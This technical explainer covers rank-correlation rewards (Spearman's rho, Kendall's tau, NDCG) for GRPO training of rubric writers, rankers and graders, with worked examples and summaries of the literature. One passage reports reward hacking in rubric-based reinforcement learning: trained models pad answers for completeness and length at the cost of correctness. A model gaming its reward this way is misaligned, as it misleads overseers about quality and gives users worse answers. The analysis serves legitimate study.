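# Rank-correlation rewards for training generators with GRPO, and when they make outputs discriminative

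## What does it mean to reward a model for ranking candidates correctly?

A rank-correlation reward is a training signal for language models that measures how well an ordering derived from the model's output agrees with a second ordering of the same items, which the people running the training trust. The closer the agreement, the higher the reward. Researchers have used these or similar rewards to train models that write grading criteria and models that sort investment funds, among others.

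The training is a form of reinforcement learning. A language model writes an output in response to a prompt, a procedure converts that output into a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Most work on ranking rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model gets no correct answer to copy at this stage, so it learns only from the reward.

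### Grading work that has no answer key

The reward for a maths problem or a piece of code is easy to compute because a program can compare the answer with a known one or run tests. A medical question usually has no such check. A good reply has to be accurate, complete and safe, and two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions like these by grading each reply against a rubric.

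A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging a piece of work. The idea comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts rubrics by level of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements. Ranking rewards mostly use rubrics close to the atomic kind, with a weight on each statement. A second model, the evaluator, checks a reply against every criterion, and the reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues have 7 to 20 criteria per question, and in one version of the method an essential criterion weighs 1.0 and an optional one 0.3.

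Gunjal and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could simply give a mark out of ten without a rubric. They used pairs of medical answers, in which practitioners had approved one answer and the other was a deliberately altered copy. Evaluators of every size picked out the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest evaluators gained the most.

But someone has to write the rubrics, and who writes them affects how well the trained model performs. In the same experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria ("response is concise") did worse than criteria written for the particular question. Models that differed only in their training rubrics were also compared on a held-out part of HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written grading criteria. The score was 32.0% when a language model wrote the rubrics without access to reference answers, 35.9%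 when it had access to them, and 34.8% when humans wrote the rubrics.

So it would be useful to train the rubric writer too, but there is no answer key for rubrics either. One way to judge a rubric is by how well an evaluator ranks candidates when using it.

### From a rubric to a reward

The generator is the model being trained. For example, *Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write rubrics for the next step of a web-research agent.

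The generator receives a research question and a record of what the agent has done so far, and it writes a rubric. One example rubric printed in the paper, about the video depth estimation system DepthCrafter, has three criteria: open the primary source with the browsing tool (weight 0.5), compare the system with two named earlier methods (0.3), and restrict the results to 2024 (0.2).

The candidates are a separate list of several actions the agent might take next. The evaluator scores each one by the weighted fraction of the rubric's criteria that it meets. With the DepthCrafter rubric, an action that only restricts the year would score 0.2, and one that also opens the primary source would score 0.7.

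The evaluator scores the candidates using the rubric, and sorting them by score gives the induced ranking. The reward is the agreement between this ranking and the reference ranking, which is the order treated as correct during training. It applies to the rubric as a whole.

The generator never receives the candidate actions, so it has to write criteria that will separate them using only the question and the history. The reward depends on the evaluator as well as the rubric. Rubrics are ordinary prose, and Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that changes in wording or formatting can shift the scores.

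The reference ranking can come from judges, meaning models or people who put the candidates in order, or from the candidates' actual results. Kang and colleagues use language models as judges. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), the candidates are repeated attempts at the same subtask, and their verified outcomes determine the reference order. That work uses a pairwise penalty instead of a rank correlation, but it also rewards a rubric more when it ranks the attempts in the same order as their outcomes.

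Comparing rankings is also practical because two rubrics for the same question may have different numbers of criteria and different score ranges, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. *GenRubric* (2026) therefore compares how generated and expert-written rubrics rank responses to 700 queries from healthcare, finance, law and long-form research.

### Spearman's rho, with four candidates

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written as the Greek letter rho. For n candidates,

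ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a candidate's ranks in the two orderings, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The value is 1 when the orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. This version of the formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score. Kang and colleagues then rescale it to (ρ + 1)/2, so that the reward runs from 0 to 1.

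Suppose the reference ranking orders four candidates A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A generator writes a rubric, and the evaluator uses it to score the candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Reference rank | Rubric score | Induced rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The induced order is A, C, B, D. The squared differences add up to 2, and n(n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The reward is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9.

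With four candidates, the reward simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. It can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Swapping two neighbours in the correct ranking lowers the reward by 0.1, whether they are at the top of the list or the bottom. Because the formula squares the differences, large displacements lower the reward far more. If the rubric had swapped A and D and left the middle two in place, Σd² would be 18 and the reward 0.1.

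A rubric that sorts candidates at random gets an average reward of 0.5, but it can score much higher on a single short list. Of the 24 possible orders of four candidates, one is perfect and three others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order gets 0.9 or better one time in six. A high reward on one short list is therefore weak evidence that the rubric is good, and evidence for the method has to come from averages over many lists.

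### Two ways to fail to discriminate

Kang and colleagues want rubrics that are "discriminative rather than merely plausible". A discriminative rubric has to meet two requirements, and it can meet either without the other. Its scores have to spread out, so that candidates of different quality do not all get the same score, and they have to put the candidates in the right order.

Take spread. Imagine a rubric for the four candidates whose criteria are that the answer is on topic, is written in clear English and contains nothing dangerous. Nobody would object to any of these. If all four candidates meet all of them, though, every score is 1.0 and there is nothing to sort. (How the reward should treat tied scores is a problem of its own.)

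Something similar happens in real evaluations. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models 319 questions on clinical guidelines. The weakest model got 311 right and the strongest 318. The questions test knowledge a medical model should have, but they barely separate these ten models. They might separate ten weaker models well, so spread depends on both the rubric and the candidates.

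*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, selects rubric items directly by how much their scores vary across responses. After each round of sampling, it drops every item on which all the responses received the same score, then ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps the top ones. Standard deviation does not depend on which responses score higher, so an item that scores weak responses above strong ones can rank as high as an item that works as intended.

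*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as discriminative if preferred responses score higher when the evaluator applies it. For each pair of responses, most of the rubric's reward is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This part of the reward is zero when the scores are equal and negative when their order is wrong, so it depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

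Length is the standard example of what can make a ranking wrong. A rubric that lists many things to mention favours candidates that cover more. Zhao and colleagues prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers to clinical scenarios. The median answer from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900, and both models' rubric scores rose with length. That alone does not prove the ranking was wrong, since a detailed answer may contain more of what a doctor needs.

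Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model against rubrics, then had strong language models compare it with the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model when they were given the rubric and the untrained model when they weren't. The gains were mainly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse. The link to longer answers is correlational, and the verdicts without a rubric are only models' opinions, but one would expect this pattern if the rubrics were putting responses in the wrong order.

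Spearman's rho requires the scores to differ, but the size of the differences doesn't affect it. In the four-candidate example, suppose D is the longest answer and A the shortest, and a rubric that favours length gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The spread is as wide as in the original example, but the order is exactly backwards, so ρ is −1 and the reward is 0. Scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 would earn the full reward of 1 because their order is correct.

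### What the model's output can be

In the setup described so far, the generator writes a single rubric that is used to rank the whole candidate list. Other researchers apply ranking rewards to quite different outputs, and results from one setup don't necessarily apply to another.

In some work, the output is itself a ranking. In *FinRankGRPO*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model recent financial news and have it rank 15 exchange-traded funds from best to worst. The reference ranking is the order of the funds' actual returns over the following week. A program extracts the model's list and computes Spearman's rho, without a rubric or evaluator. They chose rho over measures that put more weight on the top of the list because building a portfolio requires a reliable order throughout. They also rescale it differently. A negative rho stays as it is, while a positive rho is mapped to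 a value of at least 0.5, so the reward jumps by half a point as the correlation crosses zero. A list with missing, duplicated or invented funds gets −1. *REARANK* (2025) uses a similar structure to rank search passages, with a reward based on relevance measures.

A model that outputs a ranking directly can only get the order wrong. It can't fail to separate the candidates, because a valid ranking puts exactly one in each place. However, the ranking can't be used to score candidates added later, whereas a rubric can.

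In the last and least intuitive arrangement, each output is a single score, so the ranking exists only across prompts. *PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two sentences are in a stated respect. For example, a three-point shot and a free throw are similar as activities but dissimilar in distance from the basket. The model's scores for all the sentence pairs in a training batch form one ranking, and human ratings of the same pairs provide the reference ranking.

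If every output in the batch received the same correlation as its reward, a few bad scores would lower the reward for all the good ones. Song and colleagues instead reward each output for its own rank. They divide the distance between its rank and its correct rank by the largest possible distance, then subtract the result from 1. If A, B, C and D are four separate prompts with the scores in the table above, the outputs for A and D are ranked correctly and receive 1 each, while those for B and C are one place off and receive 2/3 each. A rubric that produced those four scores would have received a single reward of 0.9. Because ranks depend on the rest of the batch, the same score for the same sentences can receive different rewards in different batches.

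*ERank* (2025) falls between these arrangements. Its model also scores one document at a time for a search query, but the reward depends on how the scores order all the documents for that query, 20 of them in training. The reward therefore compares scores within a proper candidate list, even though the model never sees the whole list.

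## How does rank agreement differ from scoring each candidate separately?

The most direct alternative to rewarding a ranking is a pointwise reward, which compares each candidate's score separately with a correct score. A pairwise reward depends on whether two candidates are in the right order. A listwise reward, such as one computed from Spearman's rho, depends on the order of a whole list. These names describe the reward, not how many candidates the model reads at once.

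A pointwise reward also requires a trusted score for every candidate, while a pairwise reward requires only a judgment of which of two candidates is better. Trusted scores are especially awkward for rubrics, because different rubrics have different score ranges.

### Accurate scores in the wrong order

Suppose candidates A, B, C and D have reference quality scores of 9, 7, 5 and 2 out of 10. Here are three sets of scores a model might give them.

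| Scores for A, B, C, D | Mean absolute error | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.25 | no order to compare |
| 7, 8, 5, 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The scores in the top row have the largest average error of the three, but they rank the candidates in the correct order. The constant score of 6 has a smaller average error but gives no basis for choosing between the candidates. The bottom row has by far the smallest error, yet it ranks the wrong candidate first.

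Squaring the errors doesn't change this. One experiment in *ERank* uses the pointwise reward 1 − (s − t)²/100 for a score s with reference score t. Averaged over the four candidates, the reward is 0.87 for the perfectly ordered scores, 0.93 for the constant score and 0.99 for the scores with A and B in the wrong order.

A pointwise reward can also push scores together when a model is uncertain, and on a coarse scale this can favour ignoring weak evidence about the order. Suppose one of two answers deserves a 9 and the other a 3, and the model assigns a 55% probability to the first being the 9. The scores with the smallest expected squared error are then 6.3 and 5.7. If scores must be whole numbers, both become 6 and the order is lost. If the reward is instead 1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for a tie, the model does best by using the weak evidence and ranking the first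 answer higher, which has an expected reward of 0.1 compared with 0 for a tie.

Some of this difference comes from the scale rather than from scoring candidates separately. *ERank* tested one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on three scales without further training. When the score was the model's probability of answering "yes, relevant", it was usually very close to 0 or 1, so many candidates scored nearly the same. Ranking quality on BRIGHT, a search benchmark that requires reasoning, was 20.8 with yes or no, 22.7 with scores from 0 to 3, and 23.2 with scores from 0 to 10. On TREC DL, a more conventional search benchmark, it rose from 60.9 to 64.1 and then 66.1.

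### What a ranking reward gives up

Because rho depends only on order, a ranking reward does not reward calibration, which is how well a score matches the quality it is supposed to stand for. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 earn the full reward because they put the candidates in the right order, so training would not correct them. Someone who accepted only answers scoring 6 or more would reject all four candidates, including the one that deserves a 9.

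Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between candidates. Suppose the reference qualities were 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0. The reference ranking would be the same as before, and swapping A and B would still lower rho by 0.2, although the two are almost equally good. Swapping C and D would lower it by the same amount, even though that puts a terrible answer above a very good one.

Rank agreement also doesn't hold scores to an absolute standard. A rubric can earn the full reward on a list of four excellent answers and on a list of four poor ones while giving both lists the same scores, so those scores can't be used to tell which list is better.

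Picking the best of several candidates requires only their order, but thresholds, averages across prompts and progress reports also depend on the score values. People who need both often combine rewards. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a robot's grasp will work. The model first learns to reproduce reference scores through supervised training, and then GRPO refines the order. In the GRPO stage, part of the reward is still 1 minus the distance between the model's score and the reference score. Song and colleagues also combine a pointwise term with their ranking terms.

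### From one pair to the whole list

Four candidates form six pairs, and a pairwise reward depends on only one of them. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, the ranking A, C, B, D puts five of the six pairs in the right order. A reward based on one randomly chosen pair would then be positive with probability 5/6.

The sixth case shows how noisy such a reward can be. If the chosen pair is B and C, this nearly perfect ranking gets no reward, while the ranking D, B, C, A gets the full reward even though B and C are the only pair it orders correctly.

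*FairJudge* (2026) uses this kind of all-or-nothing reward to train a model that compares responses. A verdict (one response wins, the other wins, or they tie) earns 2 points if it is consistent with the reference scores and 0 otherwise. The model also learns to score responses individually, with a pointwise reward that falls linearly as the error grows.

Averaging over every pair removes the luck of the draw. Kendall's tau does exactly this, on a scale from −1 to 1. If M is the number of misordered pairs, then for a list without ties

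τ = 1 − 2M / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n(n − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs. For A, C, B, D this gives 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) calls M the Kendall tau distance, and it is also the number of swaps between neighbours that it takes to put the list right.

When pairs are drawn at random, a pairwise reward and tau favour the same rankings on average, but a single value of tau summarises many more comparisons. A list of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and a list of 20 contains 190. However, tau requires a complete reference order, which is harder to get than a preference between two answers.

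### How Spearman's rho weights the same mistakes

Spearman's formula can also be written as a count of misordered pairs, but unlike in tau, each pair counts in proportion to how far apart its members are in the reference ranking.

To see why, number the candidates by their reference rank, so that candidate i belongs in place i. Let rᵢ be the place it actually gets. Then d = i − rᵢ, and

Σd² = Σi² + Σrᵢ² − 2Σi·rᵢ

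Both rankings use each number from 1 to n once, so Σrᵢ² equals Σi². The expression simplifies to

Σd² = 2Σi(i − rᵢ)

A candidate's rank is one more than the number of candidates above it, so i − rᵢ is the number of candidates that belong above i minus the number ranked above it. Candidates above i in both rankings cancel out, which leaves the number that belong above i but were ranked below it, minus the number that belong below i but were ranked above it.

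Now take one misordered pair, with reference ranks a and b, where a is the better rank and so the smaller number. Candidate a belongs above b but came out below it. This adds 1 to the difference for b, which the sum multiplies by b. It also subtracts 1 from the difference for a, which the sum multiplies by a. The pair therefore contributes b − a, its distance in the reference ranking. Adding up all the misordered pairs gives

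Σd² = 2 × Σ(b − a)

The ranking A, C, B, D has one misordered pair, whose members are 1 place apart in the reference. Σd² is twice the total distance, so it is 2. The ranking D, B, C, A has five misordered pairs. In the reference, A and D are 3 places apart, A and C are 2 apart, as are B and D, and the other two pairs are 1 apart. These distances add up to 9, so Σd² is 18. Both results match the usual formula.

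If W is the total distance of the misordered pairs, rho takes the same form as tau:

ρ = 1 − 2W / (n(n² − 1)/6)

In each formula, the divisor is the value of M or W when the list is completely reversed. Tau counts every misordered pair once, while rho counts a misordered pair nine places apart nine times as much as a misordered pair of neighbours. The table shows how much each measure falls for a single swap in an otherwise perfect list.

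| Candidates | Neighbours swapped: rho | Neighbours swapped: tau | First and last swapped: rho | First and last swapped: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Swapping the first and last of ten correctly ranked candidates lowers rho 81 times as much as swapping two neighbours, and lowers tau 17 times as much. A generator that learns to put two swapped neighbours in the right order gains 0.012 in rho, or 0.006 on the 0-to-1 scale that Kang and colleagues use.

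For short lists the choice hardly matters. With four candidates or fewer, tau and rho never disagree about which of two rankings is better, although rho sometimes separates rankings that tau treats as equal. Disagreements start at five. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, and compare two attempts:

- B, C, D, A, E drops the best candidate to fourth place and gets everything else in the right order. Three pairs are wrong, with a total distance of 6. Tau is 0.4 and rho is 0.4.
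- C, B, A, E, D reverses the top three and swaps the bottom two. Four pairs are wrong, but their total distance is only 5. Tau is 0.2 and rho is 0.5.

Tau is higher for the first attempt, and rho is higher for the second. If these were the only two outputs in a GRPO group, the choice of measure would determine which one training reinforced.

Putting so little weight on neighbours is probably reasonable when they are nearly equal in quality, because mixing them up does little harm and their reference order may be close to arbitrary. But if all the candidates are good and the rubric is meant to find the differences between them, most of the useful information is in the comparisons that rho weights least. Rank distance is also only a proxy for distance in quality, so two neighbours can be far apart in quality, like the answers rated 8.8 and 2.0 above.

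*What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* takes the opposite approach to rho. Its pairwise reward compares each grasp only with those closest to it in the reference ranking, to focus training on ambiguous grasps near the line between success and failure. For each pair, a formula converts the reference scores into a probability p that one grasp is better than the other, and the model's scores into a second probability q. The reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), or zero if that is negative. Even among these neighbours, when two grasps have almost the same reference score, the reward is close to zero whatever scores the model gives, because p is close to one half.

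### Mistakes at the top and at the bottom

Tau, like rho, gives equal weight to the top and bottom of a list. Search evaluations usually use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top because few people read past the first results.

To compute it, one divides the relevance of the item in place j by log₂(j + 1) and adds up the results. The divisor is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second, 2 for third and 2.32 for fourth. Dividing the total by the total for the ideal order gives the NDCG. With the reference qualities 9, 7, 5 and 2 as relevance scores, swapping two neighbours has these effects:

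| Pair swapped | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (top) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.956 |
| B and C (middle) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.984 |
| C and D (bottom) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.988 |

The swap at the top lowers NDCG about three and a half times as much as the one at the bottom, even though C and D are further apart in quality than A and B. NDCG still retains some information about the size of the gaps because it uses the relevance scores themselves, not just their order. This means a reference ranking alone isn't enough to compute it. Many versions stop at a fixed depth. NDCG@10, for instance, ignores everything below tenth place.

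*Rank-GRPO* (2025) uses the unnormalised version, DCG, to train a model that recommends items in conversation. The model writes its list from the top down, so an item can't affect the places above it. Each item's reward therefore includes only the part of the DCG sum from its own place onwards.

Another way to emphasise the top is to count exact matches, with more points for higher positions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) includes a "Borda" reward, which with four options gives 4 points for the correct item in first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, then divides the total by 10. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, the ranking A, C, B, D gets 0.5. Both B, C, D, A and the complete reversal D, C, B, A get 0, because every item is in the wrong place. Tau is 0 for B, C, D, A and −1 for the reversal, which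 better reflects that the first ranking keeps B, C and D in the right relative order.

Which end of the ranking matters depends on how it is used. An agent that scores four possible actions and takes the best one makes the same choice even if the third and fourth are swapped, so a top-weighted reward fits that task better than rho. When the scores serve as training rewards for another model, the bottom matters too, because training discourages low-scoring outputs as well as encouraging high-scoring ones.

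### What researchers chose, and what they found

The systems below output scores or orders directly, without a rubric or an evaluator.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's tau to teach a language model to grade. The model reads a question with several responses and writes a score for each one. Its reward is the tau between the order of those scores and a reference order from preference data, with a tied pair counting as zero. With two responses, tau can only be 1, 0 or −1, so the reward becomes pairwise.

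The same model also answers open-ended questions. It samples several answers, grades them itself, and uses the grades directly as rewards in GRPO. The gaps between grades matter here, even though the tau reward ignores them. Suppose the model gives four of its answers 10, 9, 8 and 1. The average is 7, so three answers are above it and the update reinforces them. With grades of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 4 and the update reinforces only one. The order is the same in both cases, so the tau reward doesn't favour either set of grades.

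The grading worked well in practice. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher, a version trained on preference data and reasoning problems scored 85.15. A separate grading model with the same output format, trained only on preference data, scored 83.55, and a conventional reward model that scores one response at a time scored 79.68. A version trained without preference data, and therefore without the tau reward, scored 62.39, so the preference training was necessary. Lu and colleagues varied the data mixture but not the form of the ranking reward, so these results don't show that tau was a better choice than rho or a pointwise reward.

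In *RoboReason*, Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models to sort shuffled frames of a robot video by time, and objects in an image by distance from the camera or from left to right. They first tried a reward of 1 for a completely correct order and 0 otherwise, then Spearman's rho, and "ultimately settled on" Kendall's tau. They give no figures for the rejected rewards, so their preference rests on their experience rather than on reported measurements.

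For lists of three, the choice between tau and rho probably makes little difference, because both sort the six possible orders into the same four levels: 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1 for tau, and 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for rho. The all-or-nothing reward is workable too, since a random guess is right one time in six. They also used lists of five, where the measures can differ more and a random guess is right only one time in 120.

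The training itself had a large effect on two of the three tasks. Anupam and colleagues used 700 examples per task and sampled six outputs per prompt. For Qwen2-VL-2B with three items, the share of completely correct orders changed as follows.

| Task | Before training | Supervised training | GRPO with tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames by time | 17.33% | 16.00% | 21.67% |
| Objects by distance | 15.66% | 36.00% | 66.00% |
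| Objects from left to right | 16.00% | 47.66% | 67.66% |

The model started near chance on all three tasks. A graded reward raised its performance far above chance on the spatial tasks but only slightly above chance on the video task, so the form of the reward can't have been the only obstacle on the video task.

Deng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training their fund-ranking model from the same supervised checkpoint with rewards based on Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau, NDCG@3 or an exact match. The exact-match reward stayed at zero throughout the training trace they examined, which is unsurprising because 15 funds have about 1.3 trillion possible orders. The Spearman version did best, with an average rho of 0.018 on the test data, compared with 0.013 for exact match.

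Those numbers are too small to show which reward is better. For 15 items, the rho of a random order has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the average over the 314 test weeks would have a standard error of about 0.015 if the weeks were independent. The best result is barely more than one standard error above zero, and the gap between the two rewards is a third of a standard error. Predicting next week's returns from the news is unusually hard, so the same comparison on a more predictable task might be more informative.

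The clearest evidence for listwise over pointwise rewards comes from *ERank*. In training, the model scores each of 20 documents five times, and all 100 scores are sorted into one list. A relevant document's score earns 1 divided by its rank, so third place earns a third. An irrelevant document's score is penalized if it ranks above at least one relevant score, and the penalty is larger when the best relevant score ranks higher. If it ranks below all the relevant scores, it earns more the closer it is to the score the model would have given before reinforcement learning, which keeps the scores from drifting.

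In the paper's example, one relevant document receives scores of 8 and 7, and two irrelevant documents receive 8, 7, 6 and 4 between them. The relevant document's 8 gets a reward of 1 and its 7 gets 1/3. For the irrelevant documents, the 8 and 7 each get −1, and the 6 and 4 get the reward for staying close to their earlier scores.

The three runs compare this reward with an NDCG-based reward and the pointwise squared-error reward. All started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

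| Reward | BRIGHT | FollowIR | BEIR-5 | TREC DL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.0 | 11.2 | 30.0 | 68.1 | 32.8 |
| Pointwise squared error | 22.3 | 8.7 | 30.8 | 62.6 | 31.1 |
| NDCG | 21.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 33.8 |
| Reciprocal rank | 22.7 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 68.9 | 33.8 |

The pointwise reward made the model worse on average, while both listwise rewards improved it by a point. The drop is concentrated in two benchmarks, though, and on BRIGHT the pointwise reward did slightly better than NDCG. The rewards also draw on different sources of information. The pointwise reward uses scores from a teacher model, which the smaller model had already learned to imitate in supervised training, while the listwise rewards use labels that mark each document as relevant or not. Some of the listwise rewards' advantage may come from these labels. Computing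 a pointwise reward from the same labels would test this.

*GroupRank* (Sun, Long and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of reward. The model reads a query and a group of documents, then gives each document a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The reward has a term for recall (whether the relevant documents are near the top), a ranking term, and a term for the distribution of scores, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The ranking term mixes NDCG with rank-biased overlap, another measure that emphasises the top of the list. The distribution term is 1 minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of scores is from the reference distribution.

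Sun and colleagues added the distribution term because they worried that a ranking reward alone could make the scores meaningless. For example, a model might give the best document an extremely high score and all the others extremely low ones. But the term may not restore an absolute standard. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares distributions that sum to 1, and if the scores are rescaled to do so, doubling every score doesn't change the divergence.

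An ablation removed each term in turn from the reward used to train a 32-billion-parameter model and measured NDCG@10 on BRIGHT. Supervised training alone reached 40.70, and reinforcement learning with the full reward raised this to 42.18. Without the distribution term the result was 41.00, a gain of only 0.3 points, and without the ranking metrics it was 40.57, which is no gain. Most of the improvement therefore required both. These are single figures without error bars, and NDCG@10 doesn't measure calibration, but the results suggest that rewarding the scores themselves can also improve the order.

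## How does GRPO turn rank agreement into a training update?

GRPO works by comparing each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm for training on maths problems. With rubrics, one round of training goes like this:

1. The generator writes a group of G rubrics for one prompt. Kang and colleagues use groups of 8, while *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers.
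2. The evaluator applies each rubric to the candidate list, and a program computes each rubric's reward from the resulting order.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. The results are the advantages.
5. An optimiser changes the generator's weights to make rubrics with positive advantages more likely and rubrics with negative advantages less likely. It limits the size of the change and penalises drift from the starting model.

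For an output with reward r, in a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

PPO, the algorithm that GRPO modifies, trains a second model to predict rewards and compares the actual rewards with those predictions. The second model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group mean instead.

### The clipped update

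A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each. Let w be a token's probability under the updated generator divided by its probability when the generator wrote the rubric. At the start of the update, w is 1. For each token, the optimiser tries to increase

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

"Clip" keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, D measures drift, and β weights the drift penalty. The optimiser averages this expression over the tokens in each rubric and then over the group.

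If ε is 0.2, the objective gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token in a good rubric once it has risen by 20%, or to lower the probability of a token in a bad rubric once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping only limits movement in the intended direction. If a token in a good rubric has become less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the optimiser can still raise its probability. Clipping has no effect if the optimiser takes only one step per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because w is still 1 when it takes that step.

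The drift penalty for a token is D = q − ln q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model (usually a frozen copy of the starting model) divided by its current probability. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 has q = 2 and D = 0.31. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight β to 0.04, and Kang and colleagues set it to 0.005.

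Some later work on maths drops the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty is meant to keep the model close to text on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. This argument doesn't apply to a rubric's reward, because that reward depends on a language model as the evaluator.

### Why rho needs no gradient

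Rho depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, so raising one score slightly usually leaves rho unchanged, and rho jumps when two candidates swap places. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a training method that had to differentiate rho would get no signal from it.

GRPO needs only the value of rho, because the *expected* reward changes smoothly with the generator's probabilities. Suppose the generator writes one rubric with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.4p, so raising p by 0.01 raises it by 0.004. We can calculate this from the two rewards without knowing how rho produced them.

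The general version uses a standard identity. If π(y) is the probability of output y and r(y) its reward, then

∇ Σ π(y)·r(y) = Σ π(y)·r(y)·∇ log π(y)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The reward only multiplies the gradient of the generator's own log probability, which is easy to compute. The right-hand side is also an average over outputs that the generator writes, so a sample of outputs is enough to estimate it.

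The drawback is that each rubric gets a single reward, so every token in it gets the same advantage. If two useful criteria lead to a high reward, a useless third criterion in the same rubric also becomes more likely. Training can remove the useless criterion only if rubrics that contain it tend to get lower rewards over many groups.

### A worked group of eight

Suppose a generator writes eight rubrics for one list of four candidates, and the rubrics receive the rewards in the first column. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.295.

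| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.375 | +1.27 |
| 0.9 | +0.275 | +0.93 |
| 0.9 | +0.275 | +0.93 |
| 0.7 | +0.075 | +0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.42 |
| 0.3 | −0.325 | −1.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.525 | −1.78 |

The rubric with a reward of 0.6 orders the candidates slightly better than chance, but GRPO makes it a little less likely because the group's average reward is higher. Conversely, in a group with seven rewards of 0.2 and one of 0.4, GRPO reinforces the rubric that received 0.4, even though a random order would receive 0.5 on average.

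Using raw ρ instead of (ρ + 1)/2 wouldn't change these advantages, because it would double both the distance of every reward from the mean and the standard deviation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RRC* that the advantages stay the same under any rescaling that multiplies all rewards by a positive number and adds a constant. Deng and colleagues' rescaling for fund rankings isn't of this kind because it jumps at zero, so it does affect the advantages.

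The scale also matters when the total reward has another term. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the rescaled measure by 0.1 and raw rho by 0.2. A bonus of 0.15 for correct formatting would therefore outweigh the swap under the rescaled measure but not under raw rho.

This may explain a result from Wang and colleagues. They multiplied a ranking-based reward by factors from 0.05 to 10 and found that performance was stable up to about 0.5 but declined above 1. They suggest that large factors amplify noise and make the normalisation unstable. But by their proof, the factor should cancel out if the ranking reward is the only term. In their experiments with explicit reasoning, they also add a format reward of 0 or 1. If the scaling test included this format reward, a large factor would have made it too small to matter.

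### When every output earns the same reward

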